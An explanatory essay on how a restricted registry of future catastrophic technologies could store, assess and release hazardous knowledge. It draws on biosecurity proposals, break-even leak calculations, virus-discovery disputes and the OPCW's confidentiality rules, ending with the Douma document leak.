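# Restricted registries of future catastrophic technologies: how to keep, assess and release dangerous knowledge

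## What a restricted registry of future dangers is and who has proposed one

A restricted registry of future dangers is a store of written entries about technologies that could one day cause a catastrophe, open only to vetted people. Its designers choose how detailed the entries are, from a sentence to a full technical file. A government agency, an international body or a private institute could act as custodian, holding the store and enforcing its rules. The basic rule is need-to-know, which means that a person sees only what their task requires, however trustworthy they are. The custodian can also set stricter conditions for more hazardous entries (tiered access) and divide the store into compartments whose readers cannot see one another's material.

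Nobody appears to have published a plan for a registry covering catastrophic technologies as a whole. The closest are two proposals from biosecurity, the field that works to prevent the misuse of biology. Software security, arms control and intelligence agencies have each dealt with parts of the same problem.

Defenders cannot prepare for a danger that nobody has described to them, but a description that is useful to them may also be useful to an attacker. The physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem in the 1930s, after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that someone in Szilard's position will persuade few people without giving reasons, but will spread the dangerous knowledge by giving them. A registry would let such a person explain the danger without publishing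 it.

### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the terms that most later writers use. It defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Four of these forms matter for a registry, and household burglary gives a harmless example of each.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the four-digit code that switches off a particular alarm. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, a burglar can use the idea that people hide spare keys under flowerpots. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already known, as when a neighbourhood newsletter warns that back windows are the weak spot on the street. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, sometimes without noticing, as when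 a boy learns how to climb in over the porch by watching his older brother.

A custodian therefore cannot make an entry safe just by deleting the technical details, since the idea remains. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb could be very simple, but refused to describe the simplest method. Another physicist, Peter Zimmerman, read the interview and worked out a design. The remaining obstacle was the nuclear material, which is hard to make and under international control.

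A catalogue of dangers is more dangerous than its separate entries because someone has already selected them from a much larger number of possibilities, perhaps ranked them, and gathered them in one place. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones, so the better defenders become at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary.

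Some invented numbers illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 published ideas to try, five of them would work, and each takes a month to test. Testing in random order, the attacker needs about 167 months on average to reach the first success (1,001 divided by 6), or nearly 14 years. If the attacker instead has a list of ten of these published ideas that includes all five that work, the average falls to under two months (11 divided by 6).

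Bostrom notes that secrecy can create an attention hazard, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He adds that clumsy suppression often backfires. Outsiders who know that a registry exists can likewise infer that it holds something worth stealing. Bostrom still thinks that studying large risks probably reduces them on balance, though he presents this as something one likes to believe and does not try to prove it.

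### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The case for a restricted registry rests on how bad a future discovery could be. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation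 even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to arrive, and treats the two as ends of a range. How useful a reader thinks a registry would be depends largely on where they stand on that range, because in a friendly world it would mostly hinder science.

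Even in a vulnerable world, secrecy may only buy time. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and that the US government had banned nuclear physics to protect the secret. Barred physicists would speculate about the reason for the ban, and some would guess it. Insiders (people with authorised access) would reveal the secret by accident or pass it to foreign governments. Scientists abroad would discover it independently (rediscovery). He expects the secret to get out "sooner or later – probably sooner". On this account, a registry's value depends on what defenders manage to do before then.

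Faster science, especially AI-driven science, shortens that interval and fills the registry faster. Nielsen observes that dangerous weapons are rarely found by chance and come instead from improved understanding that directs a search. AI systems that improve understanding across many fields would therefore produce more candidates for entry, and other people using the same systems would rediscover the dangerous ideas sooner. To take invented figures again, a panel with 2,000 hours a year can give 100 candidates 20 hours each. If the number of candidates grows tenfold and the panel's hours stay the same, each gets two hours. The panel could use AI for some of the assessment, but then the AI system and whoever runs it would also have access to the dangerous material.

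### Storing, assessing and blocking

Discussions of hazard lists often conflate storing, assessing and blocking, which need different readers. Storing means keeping a record that someone can find later. It requires a trustworthy custodian, who need not understand the contents. Assessing means judging how likely and how severe a harm is, which takes experts who read the details and argue about them. Blocking means using the list to stop misuse, for instance by checking customers' orders against it.

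DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, shows that these activities can be separated. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers should make DNA as a service, so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine. A provider has to recognise a dangerous order, but its staff do not need to know why it is dangerous, and with cryptographic screening they do not need to see the list of dangerous sequences. A proposal that sounds like a registry may cover only one of the three activities, and both proposals below are stronger on assessment than on storage.

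### The Maryland proposal

John Steinbruner led the first of them at the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies. Concern about biology was already growing. In *Dual Use Biotechnology Research*, Harris (2007) names an Australian experiment with mousepox, a virus of mice, as the case that first alerted some scientists and policy-makers to the danger. Steinbruner (2002) set out an early version in *Protective Oversight of Biotechnology*, five months after the attacks of September 11. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007) described the full design, a Biological Research Security System that would bind every country by treaty.

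It mainly works by reviewing experiments before they start. A licensed scientist at a licensed laboratory fills in questionnaires about a proposed project, and a committee weighs its benefits against its risks. Local committees review work that could make otherwise unthreatening organisms more destructive, and national bodies review work with agents that governments already list as threats. An international authority reviews the few projects that could endanger an appreciable fraction of humanity. The group surveyed journal articles from 2000 to mid-2005 and estimated that the rules would have covered about 310 facilities and 2,574 researchers in the United States. Only 12 of those facilities and 185 of those researchers would have answered to the international authority alone.

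This system would store information about research projects. Each level would keep its own applications and final reports on its own server. The group built prototype software in which a higher level could not open a lower level's files without permission. The international authority would also run a database, readable only by specified employees, of the most dangerous projects, the researchers involved and the relevant strains.

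Results would normally be open. In rare cases, a review body could approve a project but restrict its results. Anyone with a legitimate need for them in research, public health or medical practice could still apply for access, which would depend on professional qualifications and documented responsibility, regardless of nationality. The custodian would document the access and hold the reader to rules on sharing the material. Steinbruner and colleagues cite as a precedent the US National Academy of Sciences' handling of a 2002 study on agricultural bioterrorism, whose sensitive parts readers could obtain after a written request and an interview.

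To decide what to restrict, the group adapted criteria that an American panel under Dale Corson had drawn up in 1982 with the Soviet Union in mind. All of them must hold before a restriction applies:

- The technology is moving fast and the step from science to use is short.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production methods.
- It would give a would-be maker of biological weapons a significant capability soon.
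- Nobody else is an unprotected source of the same information.
- The restriction would not seriously hamper people responsible for public health.

The fourth condition is demanding. If a laboratory elsewhere has the same result and does not guard it, the case for restriction fails.

Steinbruner and colleagues acknowledge that there were no agreed guidelines for restricting results and no agreed process for choosing who could read them. They also expected companies and defence establishments to resist outside review. They criticised existing control lists for leaving out pathogens that are now conceivable but do not yet exist. However, their own system creates a record only when a scientist applies to do research, so as a registry of future dangers it would omit any that nobody has applied to work on.

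### The RAND working paper

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) found in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* that institutions still lacked clear guidance on when to publish hazardous findings, despite a dispute over bird flu research in 2012 and a succession of US government policies on risky biology. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and wrote the framework for its Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies. The framework goes beyond lists of known pathogens to cover newer areas such as AI in biology.

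Researchers answer a first set of questions when they propose a project, a longer set within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint, and both sets again at the end. The forms take about an hour and a half in the first round. Researchers score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, and the adjusted averages place the project on a five-by-five grid with four outcomes. Low-risk work proceeds freely. Intermediate-risk work proceeds, but researchers publish it without hazardous methods or data. High-risk work also proceeds, but researchers share the results only with select audiences on a need-to-know basis. Critical-risk work does not proceed. The centre's leadership decides and may ask a review board for advice.

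Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid groups very small likelihoods together, so a chance of 0.01 per cent and a chance of 1 per cent get the same score. For a hypothetical event that would kill ten million people, those chances correspond to 1,000 and 100,000 expected deaths. A registry of future catastrophes would mostly contain unlikely and extremely severe events, and for these Atanda and colleagues recommend careful judgment and direct calculation.

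The framework has no central store. The nearest equivalent it suggests is for institutions to keep internal logs of the projects they assessed, what they decided and why. It does not settle who belongs to the select audiences, who looks after withheld results over the years, or when a result should be released. One member of the authors' expert panel cautioned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even on need-to-know terms.

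### The case for openness

By contrast, a committee of the US National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine concluded in the National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) that constraints on the flow of information were unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse, would make it harder for society to protect itself, and were ultimately "likely to weaken national and human security". The committee's task was to look five to ten years ahead at new biological threats, which is close to a registry's task.

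Several arguments support openness. Researchers build defences from one another's published results, and critics find mistakes sooner when they can see the work. Official secrecy mainly covers work that a government does or pays for, while private companies and other countries also produce knowledge beyond its reach. The committee also feared over-classification, which means keeping information secret when its release would do too little harm to justify secrecy. It saw this risk because thousands of American officials could classify information and the standards became subjective where the dangers were poorly understood. An earlier Research Council committee had reached a similar view on the genomes of dangerous microbes. Its chair, Stanley Falkow, told the journalist Eugene Russo, in *NRC wants genome data unfettered*, that free exchange offered much more than "some kind of restriction or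 registration".

The 2006 National Academies committee also declined to list future threats, because it judged that science was moving so quickly that a list would stay useful for months rather than years. Instead, it grouped technologies by shared features and called for continual reassessment. Science has sped up since then, which makes the objection harder to meet. A registry can meet it only through steady revision, which takes experts' time for old entries as well as new ones. Old entries need review because a technology's danger can change with circumstances. Nielsen points out, for example, that whether something can start a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

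The committee's position is a judgment about science policy, and it did not measure the harms that restriction causes or prevents. It opposed broad control over fundamental research, which would affect far more people than a short list of exceptional hazards. It accepted classification where national security required it, and it wanted better scientific advice inside the intelligence agencies and more sharing of threat analysis with other countries. A small registry could fit within the exception for national security, but the people running it would have to find their mistakes without the outside critics on whom the committee relied.

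## Deciding whether to record a hazard

Even a small registry needs a way to decide what goes into it. Someone who suspects that a technology could cause a catastrophe can leave the idea unwritten, record only a pointer to it, record it in full under restriction, or publish it.

An idea that nobody writes down cannot leak from the registry. However, few people know of it, so nobody prepares a defence, and a well-meaning researcher may run into the danger without warning. The custodian can instead record a pointer, which is a short note that there is a concern in some area, with the name of a person who can explain it. A pointer lets the custodian find the concern again years later and gives a thief less than a full entry would. It still draws attention to the area, and a capable reader may work out the rest, as Zimmerman did with Taylor's crude bomb. AI systems that are good at science make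 a pointer more revealing, because they help a reader fill in what is missing.

Defenders can work from a full restricted entry and reviewers can check it, but a thief would get everything in it. Publishing the entry would reach the most defenders, but also the most attackers.

### Three rules from biosecurity

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) proposes three rules for handling dangerous findings. Researchers should anticipate the hazard before they do the work, compare how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose the information in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

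A registry should choose between a pointer and a full entry before anyone investigates the hazard closely enough to write the full one, because some choices disappear once a result exists. In the bird flu dispute, a virologist had already presented his results at a conference before a US advisory board recommended against publishing them. A loud argument at that stage is itself an attention hazard.

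Lewis and colleagues give rough guides for judging a hazard in advance. Information is more dangerous if it adds a lot to what anyone can already find, or if it can replace something else that attackers lack. It is less dangerous if an attacker would still need many other pieces, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous one. That piece may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. The hazard can also grow, for example when a technique is about to become much cheaper. Doubt about its size is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

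In two cases, comparing what good and bad actors could do with a finding led to different conclusions. At worst, someone could use the mousepox experiment to make a human disease that defeats its vaccine, which could threaten civilisation. Lewis and colleagues would therefore require a strong case for disclosure. In 2013, researchers reported a new variant of a known toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antidote was known. The worst outcome was more limited, a new weapon of terror, because even state programmes had struggled to spread toxins widely. But withholding the sequence limited the number of groups that could work on an antidote. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antidote worked. Lewis and colleagues think that wider disclosure may have done more good than harm in this case.

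Their rule on disclosure favours options between full secrecy and full publication. For example, a custodian can check who reads the material, or an author can publish a finding without pointing out how someone might misuse it. Sometimes every option increases one danger or another. Publishing the bird flu results helped potential attackers, but withholding them would have hampered the people who watch for the same changes in wild birds.

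### How the attacker's skill changes the answer

Finding a hazard and using it take different abilities. Even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is of little use without a state's resources, but one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. A custodian therefore has to assess separately who could discover a hazard and who could use it.

Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can share an easily discovered hazard widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know it already or soon will. Publicising even such a hazard is risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have discovered it alone.

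### A break-even calculation

The following example combines these considerations, using invented numbers. Suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a hazard by themselves. If the registry records it in full, the entry has a 5 per cent chance of leaking to them, whether or not they discover the hazard themselves. Attackers who know of the hazard have a 20 per cent chance of success.

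Without an entry, attackers have a 10 per cent chance of knowing of the hazard and a 20 per cent chance of success if they do, so the risk of a successful attack is 2 per cent. With an entry, the chance that they know of it rises to 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 per cent, and the risk rises to 2.9 per cent if their chance of success is unchanged. The entry reduces the risk only if the defence it makes possible cuts the attackers' chance of success by more than about 31 per cent, from 20 per cent to below 13.8 per cent.

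Now suppose that attackers have a 40 per cent chance of discovering the hazard on their own. The risk is 8 per cent without an entry and 8.6 per cent with one, so the defence needs to cut their success by only about 7 per cent. For unskilled attackers with a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the required cut is 83 per cent.

In general, if *r* is the chance of independent discovery and *l* the chance of a leak, the required cut is *l*(1 − *r*) / (*r* + *l*(1 − *r*)). The attackers' chance of success cancels out of this fraction, though it still determines how large the risk is.

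The same formula covers the other choices. Publication counts as a leak with a 100 per cent chance. Suppose a pointer also has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, and attackers who get it have a 30 per cent chance of working out the rest. The combined chance is then 1.5 per cent.

| Choice | Chance that attackers learn the hazard from the record | Required cut if discovery has chance 10% | Required cut if discovery has chance 40% |
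|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unwritten | 0% | none, but no defence follows | none, but no defence follows |
| Pointer | 1.5% | 12% | 2% |
| Full restricted entry | 5% | 31% | 7% |
| Publication | 100% | 90% | 60% |

A pointer needs the least justification of the three written forms, but it also gives defenders the least information. Publication can still be the best choice if a defence needs thousands of people to act, such as everyone who has to update a piece of software.

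A custodian would have to estimate the chance of a leak from past leaks and the number of readers, and the chance of discovery from how often separate researchers find the same thing. The result is sensitive to both estimates. In the first example, raising the leak chance from 5 to 15 per cent raises the required cut from 31 to 57 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out time. A 5 per cent chance of a leak each year becomes about 40 per cent over ten years, and a leak does more damage if it comes before the defence is ready. Attackers who discover a hazard themselves are probably better at using it than those who steal the entry, which would make the entry less harmful than the figures suggest. But a leaked file can reach many groups at once.

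Several other effects are missing. Defenders might have built the same defence without the entry. The defence might also protect against accidents and natural disasters. The registry's existence may attract thieves. If the hazard turns out not to be real, the defenders will have wasted their effort.

### The public ranking of animal viruses

People have disagreed about nearly every part of this calculation in the case of virus discovery. Researchers collect viruses from wild animals, hoping to find those that could infect people before anyone catches them. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded one such programme, PREDICT, from 2009 to 2020. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Virus Field Research* (2024) that PREDICT identified 1,173 viruses, 958 of them new.

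Scientists connected with this work then chose to publish. In *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses*, Grange and colleagues (2021) presented SpillOver, an open tool that scores animal viruses by their potential to jump to people and spread. They wanted its "watchlist" to guide governments and the search for countermeasures. According to the Global Virome Project's *SpillOver* page, the score is like a credit report based on 31 factors, and scientists can add their own data. SpillOver is in effect a small public registry of possible future dangers, ranked by risk.

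Budeski and Lipsitch (2025) found in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction* that the tool's top rankings were less predictive than they looked, because eight of its 31 factors depended on a virus having already infected people or spread widely among them. When they removed those eight and recalculated the scores, the tool's accuracy at separating human from non-human viruses fell from 0.94 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Nine of the top ten viruses changed, and eight of the new ones had no known record of infecting people.

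Attackers and defenders could therefore have learned little from the original top ten that was not already in a textbook. A version that predicts better would help both more. Even the corrected score was tested only against whether a virus infects people, a much weaker property than being able to cause a pandemic. One clear benefit of publication was that Budeski and Lipsitch could download the data and find the mistake.

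### The end of DEEP VZN

USAID launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million successor to PREDICT, in October 2021. It aimed to collect and study more than 800,000 samples to learn whether any new viruses in them could infect people. Two months after the launch, White House officials Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend privately advised the head of USAID to close the programme, BMJ Group reported in September 2023. USAID decided in June 2023 to stop funding such work, and the award ended in April 2024.

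The agency told the BMJ that its decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming", and told GAO that studying new viruses before they reach people did not fit its current priorities. Neither explanation distinguishes the risk of an accident from the risk of someone misusing the results. The BMJ's account stresses accidents, while *Could our nation’s newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that White House bodies feared foreign actors could use the data to develop weapons. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that officials judged the information itself too dangerous. Guy Palmer of Washington State University, which led the project, told The Spokesman-Review that his team had been confident it could address lawmakers' concerns.

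### Esvelt's case against looking

In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued before a US House subcommittee that governments should not try to identify particular viruses that could cause a pandemic. He reasons that an attacker needs to know which virus to use and then to obtain it, and he estimates that more than 5,000 people with doctorates already have the skills to obtain one. He reaches this rough figure by starting from two million people with relevant doctorates and assuming that one in 20 has the right kind of training and that one in 20 of those is skilled enough.

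On this account, the world is protected because nobody knows which virus to choose. Of the millions in nature, probably only a few hundred could cause a pandemic, and an attacker will not act without good evidence that a particular virus is one of them. Laboratory tests that confirm a virus's potential would supply that evidence. By Esvelt's estimate, such tests make up less than 1 per cent of virology, so stopping them would do the field little harm.

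The usual objection is that bad actors will find the dangerous viruses anyway. Esvelt replies that small groups lack the capacity to search for them, since leading scientists had spent well over $100 million without finding a truly credible threat. If a group eventually succeeded, the delay would have given defenders time to prepare. Large states could do the research, but he thinks they can be persuaded not to, because a pandemic would kill their own people too and vaccinating them beforehand would probably alert foreign intelligence.

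Esvelt also expects little defensive benefit. One company designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing the virus in advance would have saved almost no design time. On his assumptions, independent discovery is unlikely, many people could use the knowledge, and defences would hardly improve, so even a well-guarded entry would fail the break-even test. He would rather nobody produced the knowledge at all.

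His assumption about states is the weakest part. Lewis and colleagues recount that Japan started a biological weapons programme after other powers publicly renounced such weapons, which suggested that they were useful. Those were not pandemic weapons, but the case shows that governments can misjudge their own interests. The claim about small groups is also dated, because it depends on how hard the search was in 2021. AI makes rediscovery easier, which weakens the case for silence. It may also help less skilled people to use what they find, which would make each leak more serious.

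### The defence of virus discovery

Carlson, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *The future of zoonotic risk prediction*, argue that work on such prediction should continue. They estimate that scientists know only about 1 per cent of mammal viruses, and say new epidemics often resemble earlier ones closely enough for models to learn from the pattern. They want open data, easy-to-use public tools and worldwide training in risk analysis, so that the countries where outbreaks begin can use the results. They concede that the models have little training data, since researchers know of only a few hundred viruses that have jumped to people.

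The evidence for the benefits of field research on viruses is mixed. Experts told GAO that it had helped with responding to outbreaks and had contributed to the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, but that nobody can show it has prevented a pandemic, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In *Mitigating biosecurity challenges associated with zoonotic risk prediction*, however, Sandbrink, Ahuja and colleagues attribute the critical insights for vaccines to research on viruses that had already caused human outbreaks. By their count, PREDICT and its related studies cost $207 million and conclusively found one new virus that had jumped to people, which researchers found in samples from patients, not wildlife.

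One of GAO's examples suggests that some defences need little detail about the hazard. In Bangladesh, people collect palm sap in open gourds, and infected bats that drink the sap can pass on a virus. Field researchers designed bamboo screens to keep the bats out. The villagers needed to know how the virus reached them, but not its genetic sequence or how well it grows in a laboratory.

Sandbrink and colleagues propose a middle course. Researchers would keep monitoring the places where people and animals come into contact, but would stop the small share of laboratory work that confirms pandemic potential in viruses that may never reach humans. People with a legitimate need could still get access to sensitive genetic data. This position seems the best supported by the evidence, because monitoring provides most of the demonstrated benefits, while confirmation adds most of the danger. It suggests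 that a registry entry should point to a group of viruses that deserves monitoring. A custodian who ordered tests to complete the entry would create the hazard that the registry is meant to contain.

### What an entry should contain

The fields below follow from these rules and disputes. The example is an invented flaw in a door lock.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The least detail that a defender needs | One model of lock opens without its key |
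| Public knowledge | What anyone can already find, and the date of the search | Online forums discuss the model but not the flaw |
| Missing pieces | What an attacker would still need, hardest first | A tool that few shops sell |
| Likely attackers | Who could find the hazard, and who could use it | Few burglars could find it, but most could use it |
| Worst outcome | The most serious plausible harm | Burglaries in 40,000 homes |
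| Defence | What the entry makes possible, and who must know what | The maker can replace one part, but needs the full details |
| Evidence | What the assessors knew and when, and how sure they were | Two tests on a single lock, so confidence is low |
| Decision | The form of record, and who chose it | Full restricted entry, chosen by two named reviewers |
| Reason for secrecy | The specific harm that secrecy prevents | Burglars could use the flaw before the maker replaces the part |
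| Review date | A fixed date, and events that bring it forward | In six months, or as soon as someone publishes the flaw |

The missing pieces are the most sensitive field because they show an attacker where to direct effort. A custodian can store them in a separate compartment and let more people read the rest of the entry. The evidence needs a date so that later reviewers can judge a prediction by what its authors knew at the time, as Budeski and Lipsitch suggest for testing virus rankings.

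The reason for secrecy has to be specific enough for someone to dispute. In June 2025, a US stop-work order called another virus research network unsafe for Americans but did not explain the risks, according to a news report carried by SafetyNews. A reviewer cannot check such a vague reason or tell when it no longer applies. In the lock example, the reason for secrecy ends once the maker has replaced the part.

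The review date should depend on how fast the facts are changing. If the high price of a technique limits the danger, the entry needs an early review when that price is falling. If someone else publishes the hazard, the custodian should review the entry at once, because secrecy may then keep the information only from defenders.

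## Choosing who keeps the registry

A custodian may have to look after the entries for decades. It could be a national government, an international organisation or an independent foundation.

A national government has the most legal power. It can classify the entries, vet the readers, prosecute anyone who leaks and pay for the work from taxes. But a change of policy can end a programme quickly, as when USAID decided to stop funding DEEP VZN less than two years after launching it. Other countries would also have reason to distrust a national registry, because a secret list of ways to cause a catastrophe looks to outsiders like the early stage of a weapons programme.

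An international organisation can earn wider trust because many states help run it. It cannot imprison anyone, so it depends on its members to punish leaks. It also depends on them for money. For example, the October 2025 agenda of the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) included multi-year payment plans for member states that owed contributions (OPCW, 2025).

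Members can also remove an organisation's leader. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, before his term ended. The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, found that they had acted at the insistence of the United States, but by then Bustani had a successor. The legal analysis *Casenote* describes the ruling as an attempt to set aside a decision by the OPCW's full membership.

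A foundation can choose its own readers and need not answer to any group of states, but it has only contracts and the law of its host country to rely on, and that country's government or courts may be able to demand its files. An endowment can pay for storage indefinitely, as it does for some restricted research data at IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Without an endowment, the registry lasts only as long as its donors stay interested. A foundation with a 2 per cent chance of closing each year (an invented figure) has about a 55 per cent chance of still existing after 30 years. Its founding documents should therefore name who would take over the entries or destroy them.

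| | National government | International organisation | Independent foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can classify, vet and prosecute | Can discipline staff, but needs members to prosecute | Can enforce contracts under its host country's law |
| Trust abroad | Low among rivals | Higher, but members may expect to see the entries | Depends on its founders, donors and host country |
| Funding | Taxes, while the policy lasts | Contributions, which members may pay late | Endowment or donations |
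| Survival over decades | The state will probably last, but the programme may not | Treaties are hard to end, but members can weaken the organisation | Poor without an endowment and a named successor |

The OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have guarded sensitive information about dangerous technologies for decades, so their experience is the best available evidence of how well international custody works.

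### How the OPCW protects information

The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. Its inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants, where they see the secrets of armed forces and companies. States are more willing to admit inspectors if the OPCW can protect what they learn. Members last revised its confidentiality policy in November 2017, and OPCW (2017) gives the full text. The decisions listed in the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* include no later revision, although members changed the procedures of its disputes body in 2022.

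The OPCW may ask a state only for the information it needs to do its job, and it must make each request as precise as possible. Inspectors must not seek, record or keep confidential information unrelated to the convention. If their equipment picks some up by accident, they may have to clean the equipment or leave parts of it behind. Photographs and plans that they need only for inspecting one facility can stay locked up there, so that headquarters doesn't hold a copy that it could lose.

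A state that provides confidential information chooses its classification. If the state does not mark the information, the Director-General sets a provisional level and consults the state. When OPCW staff write a confidential document themselves, the author proposes a level and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision. The policy has three levels, based mainly on the harm that unauthorised disclosure would do:

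- OPCW Restricted, for information whose disclosure would be prejudicial to the convention or to the interests of a state, company or person.
- OPCW Protected, for information whose disclosure may cause them substantial damage.
- OPCW Highly Protected, for information whose disclosure would cause serious damage, including damage to national security or commercial secrecy.

Even unclassified OPCW material is not automatically public. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Odette Melono (2024), then Deputy Director-General, announced a further marking, OPCW Official, for everything unclassified.

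A document that draws on several confidential sources is normally classified at least as high as the most sensitive of them, and higher if the combination is more sensitive than its parts. A registry could adopt this rule unchanged, since a collection of hazards is more dangerous than the separate entries.

The OPCW's rule on how long secrecy lasts is a worse model. Classification has no end date unless the state sets one, and the OPCW needs the state's written consent to lower or remove it. Eight states have declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, and all have since destroyed them. The OPCW's report on its work in 2024 (OPCW, 2025) names seven of them and calls the other "a State Party", because that country asked for its name to be treated as highly protected. *Questions of Confidentiality*, on the website Al-Bab, identifies the country as South Korea. This looks like over-classification,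 but only the country concerned can end it.

### Who can read OPCW files

At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a document's classification level determines how staff must handle it. Access depends on need-to-know, and nobody gets it through rank alone. Each job description specifies what access the job requires. Staff also need written permission, case by case, for Highly Protected material, and the Director-General makes the final decision on who needs to know. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gets access to confidential information about that state.

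The OPCW records who has had access to each confidential item and when. Staff normally need a senior colleague's consent to copy Highly Protected material, and each copy has a number. Where possible, staff store information about a facility under a code, so that a stray file does not identify the facility. The internal oversight office, which is separate from the units that run the system, audits whether those units follow the rules.

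Member states have a stronger claim to access than staff do. Each has an unconditional right to the data it needs to be sure the others are complying with the convention, however that data is classified. The same right would be dangerous in a registry. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 193 governments could read an entry and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent in the first year and 85 per cent over ten years.

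Every staff member signs a secrecy agreement that outlasts the job. According to the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), the standard agreement runs for five years after employment ends. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes the obligation as continuing after staff leave but mentions no time limit. Five years would be too short for registry entries that could stay dangerous for decades.

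### Release, breaches and disputes

At the OPCW, "release" means disclosure to anyone outside the organisation and its member governments. The Director-General may publish general information, and unclassified information about a state if that state agrees. Confidential information about a state can go to an outside body if the state requests it or consents. Otherwise the Executive Council or the conference of all members decides, and the Director-General has to seek the state's written consent. The OPCW can attach conditions to a release, such as showing a document on a screen during a meeting or requiring the recipient to destroy it after a set period.

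Any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, whatever the intention or the consequences. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure also violates the rules, even if no outsider sees the material. The Director-General must investigate if the facts support a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules, or if a member state alleges a breach. The people directly involved receive the full report, and member states can request a version without the confidential details.

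The Director-General can discipline current staff under the staff rules. The Director-General can also censure former staff in writing, ban them from future employment or withdraw financial benefits, all without consulting the disciplinary committee. In a serious case, the Director-General can waive a person's immunity so that a member state can prosecute.

If a breach leads to a dispute between a state and the OPCW, the Confidentiality Commission can hear it. States nominate its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries to mediate first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding ruling only between two states that have agreed to accept one. The Permanent Court of Arbitration provides administrative support so that the commission does not depend on the OPCW's management.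 Melono explained that its members practise on mock disputes. Employees cannot bring complaints against the organisation to the commission, which mattered in the OPCW's best-known leak.

### The leak of the Douma documents

In April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, near Damascus, in what appeared to be a chemical attack. In March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible. In 2023, a separate OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force, saying it had used at least one helicopter.

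Two months after the mission's final report, a website run by critics of the official account published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He argued that two gas cylinders at the scene had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest someone had staged the attack. WikiLeaks later published further documents. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* counts six by mid-December 2019, four of them about the preparation of the mission's interim report.

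Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* that the Deputy Director-General had led the inquiry with two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people. OPCW reported that Henderson engaged university professors to help with his study after his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but forensic analysis found Highly Protected files on it. He also sent the professors drafts from a private email account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to know its contents.

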